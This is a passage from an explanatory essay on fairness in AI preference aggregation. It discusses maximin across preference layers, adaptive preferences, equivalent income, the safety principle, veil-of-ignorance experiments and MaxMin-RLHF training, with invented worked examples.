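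The lowest score for each setting, with the person who gave it, is as follows:

| Layer | Agree | Neutral | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed | 3 (Chloe) | 4 (Chloe) | 1 (Ana) |
| Stated | 1 (Chloe) | 6 (Chloe) | 5 (Ben) |
| Endorsed | 1 (Ana and Chloe) | 5 (Ana) | 3 (Ben) |

Maximin picks Neutral on every layer, but the worst-off person under Neutral is Chloe on the revealed and stated layers and Ana on the endorsed one. If the developer could also pay for one of them to see a human adviser, the choice of layer would determine who got that help. The agreement on Neutral also depends on the exact scores. If Ana's endorsed score for Neutral were 2 instead of 5, her ranking would stay the same, but maximin would pick Challenge on that layer, because Challenge's lowest score, Ben's 3, would be higher than her 2.

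### What each layer misses

Behaviour reflects what people can afford as well as what they want. Suppose some users of an assistant always choose the shorter of two answers. Some like brevity, while others pay for mobile data by the megabyte and would read the longer answer if it cost nothing extra, but their records look the same. Spending is no better a guide, since someone with €20 left at the end of the month can't spend €50 on anything. Heavy users supply most of the data and people without access supply none, so the people a service fails most may be the hardest to find in its logs.

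How a choice is set up can also favour the better-off. People usually give more weight to a loss than to an equal gain, and a policy that takes from the rich to help the poor imposes the loss on the rich. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2012), in *Behavioral Fair Social Choice*, suggest that an analyst might have ethical grounds for giving the starting position less influence in such cases, though they accept that not everyone will agree. Survey answers also depend on the set-up, so using a survey wouldn't avoid the problem.

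Statements and choices can both reflect adaptive preferences, which a person has lowered or reshaped to fit poor circumstances. Elster compared this to the fox in Aesop's fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worry mainly about deprivation, because people who have long gone without schooling or health care may stop wanting them and say they are content. For example, a widow who never went to school might use an assistant only for recipes and rate it 9 out of 10, while a lawyer who expected it to draft contracts rates it 4. A developer who applied maximin to these ratings would help the lawyer, because maximin gives priority to whoever has the lowest score.

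Reflection could undo some of this, for instance if the widow learned what other people use the assistant for. But reflection takes time, some schooling and an invitation. Someone with two jobs and no childcare will probably miss a weekend of group discussion, and a slow reader will get less out of the briefing papers.

When people don't take part, a developer may infer their preferences from their behaviour, which can hide who is worst off. Suppose Ana's endorsed scores would be 1/2/8, but nobody interviews her. The developer combines her revealed scores of 9/5/1 with the other two people's endorsed scores, and maximin picks Neutral, where the lowest score appears to be 5. If Ana had been interviewed, maximin would have picked Challenge. Her endorsed score under Neutral is only 2, well below the others', but the developer's data don't show this.

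### Is it disrespectful to correct people?

A developer who suspects that the widow has adapted could replace her answers with what it thinks she would want if she had had better chances. One reply is that this is disrespectful, because it treats a poor person's contentment as a symptom while taking a rich person's at face value. Rich people adapt too, for example by coming to feel that they need things most people do without, but few people propose correcting their preferences. The widow may also have good reasons for what she wants. Perhaps she sells the food she cooks, and recipes are the most useful thing the assistant could give her. Poor people also already have others making decisions for them, so a developer that overrules her adds to the problem it wants to solve.

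This reply is persuasive against replacing her answers, but much weaker against showing her what else the assistant can do and asking again. It also doesn't justify giving her less because she asks for less. A developer can accept her preference for recipes over contracts and still refuse to treat her satisfaction score of 9 out of 10 as proof that she needs less help than the lawyer. What she prefers is a separate question from how well off she is, and the score is not a reliable measure of either.

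### Comparing lives without comparing happiness

One way to avoid satisfaction scores is to compare what people have. Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2011), in *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare*, credit Sen with the idea that a person with more of everything is clearly better off. This would settle at least some cases, but it conflicts with respect for people's preferences. Suppose lives differ only in monthly income and in health, scored from 0 to 100, and that Dora cares mostly about health and Emil mostly about money.

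1. Dora with €3,000 and health of 50 has more of both than Emil with €2,900 and health of 45, so she is better off than he is.
2. Emil prefers that life to one with €1,100 and health of 95, so he is better off with the €2,900.
3. Emil with €1,100 and health of 95 has more of both than Dora with €1,000 and health of 90, so he is better off than she is.
4. Dora prefers €1,000 and health of 90 to €3,000 and health of 50, so she is better off with the €1,000.

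Put together, these steps imply that Dora with €3,000 and health of 50 is better off than herself. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2013), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics and Redistribution*, resolve the conflict by comparing what people have only in a reference condition, such as perfect health. For everyone else they use equivalent income, the income that, combined with perfect health, the person would consider exactly as good as their present life. If *c* is a person's income, *h* their health and ~ means "equally good in this person's view", then equivalent income *E* satisfies

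$$(E, \text{perfect health}) \sim (c, h).$$

If Dora earns €2,500, has a chronic illness, and would accept an income as low as €900 in return for perfect health, her equivalent income is €900. If two people have the same income and the same illness, the one who minds the illness more has the lower equivalent income and counts as worse off. Perfect health is a sensible reference because the comparison between two healthy people then doesn't depend on how much each would mind being ill.

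Equivalent income requires only each person's own comparisons between lives, not points or happiness scores. It requires more comparisons than Arrow's framework allows, because someone has to ask people about healthy lives that may not be available. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert conclude that Arrow's theorem shows that rankings of the available options contain too little information, not that we need a way to compare people's feelings.

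A theorem by Fleurbaey then derives maximin from conditions that look much milder. The procedure must obey the unanimity principle and rely only on which lives each person finds exactly as good as the ones on offer. It must also never count a transfer of money from a richer person to an equally healthy poorer one as a change for the worse, provided that the two have the same preferences or are both in perfect health. Any procedure that meets these conditions ranks one option above another if its lowest equivalent income is higher. The conditions express only a slight dislike of inequality, but together they give absolute priority to the worst-off. Fleurbaey and Maniquet add that this is less radical than it sounds, because people can identify the worst-off in many ways, including some that suit free-market libertarians. Most of the moral disagreement therefore shifts to who counts as worst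 off.

Equivalent income corrects for adaptation when people have become content with little, but not when they have come to want little. If Dora is cheerful about her illness but would still give up €1,600 a month to be rid of it, her cheerfulness doesn't affect her equivalent income of €900. But if she has stopped caring about health and would give up only €100, her equivalent income rises to €2,400, and she may lose her priority.

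### When equivalent income is a range

People may not know which healthy life would be as good as their own. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert doubt that someone who has been ill since birth can say how they would trade money against near-perfect health. They therefore assume only that people have partial preferences, and they base these on Bernheim and Rangel's relation, which leaves two options unranked when a person's choices conflict. They see no reason to exclude people's statements about their preferences, so a conflict between layers can also leave options unranked.

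Equivalent income then becomes a range. The lower end is the highest income that, combined with perfect health, the person would clearly find worse than their present life. The upper end is the lowest such income that they would clearly find better. Suppose Dora keeps taking overtime that aggravates her illness, so her behaviour implies an equivalent income of €2,200, but on reflection she would accept an income of €900 if it came with perfect health. Emil is slightly ill, and his preference layers nearly agree. Fay is perfectly healthy, so her equivalent income is her actual income.

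| Person | Monthly income | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | €2,500 | €900 | €2,200 |
| Emil | €1,400 | €1,150 | €1,200 |
| Fay | €1,900 | €1,900 | €1,900 |

Fay is certainly better off than Emil, because their ranges don't overlap. Dora could be worse off than Emil or better off than Fay. Emil is the worst-off of the three if we use Dora's revealed preferences, but Dora is the worst-off if we use her endorsed preferences.

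For such cases Fleurbaey and Schokkaert propose the safety principle, under which a planner should not rank someone as better off if more accurate information could show that they are worse off. In practice this means comparing the lower ends of the ranges, so Dora comes last. They concede that this ranking can be wrong but argue that the opposite mistake is more harmful. A planner who helps Dora when her true figure is €2,200 overlooks Emil, who has at least €1,150, while a planner who helps Emil when Dora's true figure is €900 overlooks someone with even less. A stricter version, the super safety principle, ranks two people only if neither end of the range contradicts the ranking. It leaves Dora and Emil unranked, because her range extends beyond his in both directions.

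A planner can sometimes judge a policy without deciding who is worst off. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert prove that, under their conditions, a policy is an improvement if the lowest lower end of anyone's range with the policy is above the lowest upper end without it. Here the lowest upper end is Emil's €1,200, so a policy that raised everyone's lower end to €1,250 would count as an improvement whether Dora or Emil had been worst off before.

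Recent survey data suggest that the safety principle can misdirect help. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, asked 2,050 Dutch adults to choose between their own life and one with perfect health, perfect social relations and less money. The survey adjusted the money after each answer to narrow the range. Respondents could also answer "I don't know", and 26% did so at some point. Burone and Decancq then scored each person by

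$$w = (1-\alpha)\times\text{lower end} + \alpha\times\text{upper end},$$

where *α* is the weight on the upper end. The safety principle corresponds to an *α* of 0. In the invented example, Dora is worst off if *α* is below 0.2 and Emil is worst off if it is above. Burone and Decancq show that any complete ranking that meets their four conditions needs some value of *α*, and that nothing in those conditions determines which.

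In the Dutch data, fewer than half of the worst-off tenth at *α* = 0 were still in the worst-off tenth at *α* = 1. Average monthly income per household member was about €1,800 in the whole sample. The worst-off tenth looked like this:

| | Lower end only | Midpoint | Upper end only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average income | €1,606 | €1,111 | €1,075 |
| Answered "I don't know" | 65% | 32% | 20% |
| Unemployed | 3.6% | 6.3% | 6.2% |

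The cautious rule mostly selected people who were undecided, and they displaced many people with low incomes and clear preferences. This is partly because the survey stopped as soon as someone answered "I don't know". A person who gave that answer to the first question received a range from zero to their full income, so their lower end was the lowest possible. A few more questions might have narrowed the range considerably. But indecision is somewhat related to hardship, since people in worse health were more likely to be undecided, perhaps because perfect health was further from anything they knew. Undecided answers also took longer, which suggests that people were thinking rather than skipping the question.

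Burone and Decancq mention the option of helping people who come out worst at both ends of the range, which would avoid choosing *α* but leave some people unranked. They also warn that people might pretend to be undecided if a wide range gave them priority. A developer who favoured users whose layers conflict would face the same risk.

### Choosing rules before knowing who they help

Whether to favour the worst-off at all is a separate question. Rawls proposed that people choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will have in society, and he expected them to protect the worst-off. Harsanyi expected them to choose the highest total welfare. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested which people choose in five online studies with 2,508 participants.

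Participants harvested trees for a bonus in groups of four. Each player had their own field, and some fields had many more trees than others. The participant chose a principle for an AI assistant, which would help either the players with the sparsest fields or whoever could gain the most trees, meaning the players with the densest fields. Some chose before learning which field they had, and others chose afterwards. The other three players in each group were computer programs, though in most of the studies participants believed they were people.

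In the first study, which had 239 participants, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil. The ratio was 2.6 and 2.2 in two studies with about 890 participants each, and 4.5 in another small study, even though its participants knew they were playing with programs. The effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts of the results. The veil may therefore have this effect only if the wording prompts people to think about who needs help.

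The researchers also checked whether people would stand by their choice. After the round, each participant was given a new field at random and chose again for an imaginary further round. The informative cases are people whose original principle had helped them but would no longer do so. The larger study without a live game gave these results:

| Original choice | Kept it after choosing behind the veil | Kept it after choosing with full knowledge |
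|---|---|---|
| Help the worst-off | 66% | 30% |
| Gather the most trees | 29% | 33% |

The veil seems to have made people more loyal to the principle of helping the worst-off, but not to the alternative. However, participants who already knew they had a sparse field could choose to help the worst-off out of self-interest, and it isn't surprising that such people switched when they moved to a dense field. Nobody behind the veil could have chosen for that reason. The gap between the groups may therefore reflect who had picked the principle for selfish reasons rather than how firmly people hold what they choose behind a veil. The second choice also came within minutes of the first and had no effect on anyone's bonus, so it was very different from looking back on a decision a year later.

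Fairness seems to have mattered more than fear of ending up last. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%. Participants explained their choices afterwards, so some may have been justifying choices they made for other reasons.

For a developer, the experiment's main limitation is that it fixed in advance who was worst off. Weidinger and colleagues used trees to measure everyone's position, so participants never had to decide whether to go by behaviour, statements or considered judgments. Even by this measure, a player's starting position didn't reliably show who would end up worst off. In the live version of the game, a player with a dense field could finish last and still get no help from an assistant that followed the principle of helping the worst-off. The researchers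 had to exclude 421 of the 707 players from the test of loyalty because their harvests didn't match the order of their fields.

The choice of participants illustrates the problem of access to reflection. Those in the first four studies lived in the United Kingdom, spoke fluent English and had completed at least 200 earlier online studies with good approval ratings. They probably follow instructions well, but they are more practised at giving considered answers than many of the people a rule for the worst-off is meant to protect.

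### Training a model for the worst-off group

Developers can build maximin into the training of a language model. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, gave an early method for doing so. It begins by sorting raters into groups. The developer sets up several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices, refits each model to its own raters, and repeats these steps until the groups settle. Training then proceeds in rounds. In each round the developer works out which group's reward model gives the language model's answers the lowest average score, and adjusts the language model to raise that score. The aim is to find the language model *π* that achieves

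$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(y)\big]-\beta\,D(\pi,\pi_0),$$

where *r_u* is the reward model for group *u*, *y* is an answer, *D* measures how far *π* has drifted from the original model *π*₀, and *β* sets the penalty for drifting.

Chakraborty and colleagues first showed what happens with a single reward model. When two groups with different tastes supplied equal amounts of data, the model predicted the choices of one group with 67% accuracy and the other with 70%. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy rose to 72% for the majority and fell to 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. They then compared the trained language models by how often their answers beat those of the original model:

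| Training method | Win rate for first group | Win rate for second group |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward model, ten to one | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Maximin | 57.5% | 60.0% |

The maximin model helped the second group and did not appear to harm the first. But it seems to have learned from evenly mixed groups, so the fair comparison is with the top row, where its advantage is smaller. GPT-4 also both simulated the raters and judged the results, and the test used only 50 prompts.

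*MaxMin-RLHF* needs a good reward model for every group, which is difficult for a small minority with little data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) tries to improve these models by learning what the groups have in common, so that data from the majority also help to model the minority. *APPA* (2026) compares training on the lowest-scoring group alone with adapting each group's weight. Training on the lowest-scoring group made the groups' results fairly equal, but the worst-off group did better under adaptive weighting.

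More basically, comparisons alone can't identify the worst-off group, because they reveal only the gaps between one group's scores for different answers. If the average scores are 2 for one group and 3 for another, adding 5 to all the first group's scores would fit its comparisons just as well but make the other group the worst off. The developer could set every group's score for the original model's answers to zero, but maximin would then favour the group that had gained least from training, which might have been the best served to begin with.

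Even with a common scale, the method protects whichever group does worst on the layer used for training. A model trained on behaviour might prioritise people who choose short answers, and make its answers even shorter. This would save money for those who choose short answers only because mobile data is expensive, but it wouldn't give them the fuller answers they want.

A developer could instead apply the safety principle to the layers and choose the setting whose lowest score, across all people and layers, is highest. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, the lowest scores are 1 for Agree, 4 for Neutral and 1 for Challenge, so Neutral wins. This assumes that the layers share a scale. It also gives the most protection to people whose layers conflict, which is the same drawback as in the Dutch survey. The 1 for Challenge comes from Ana's behaviour, but on reflection she gives it 8, so the rule would protect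 her from the setting she most wants.
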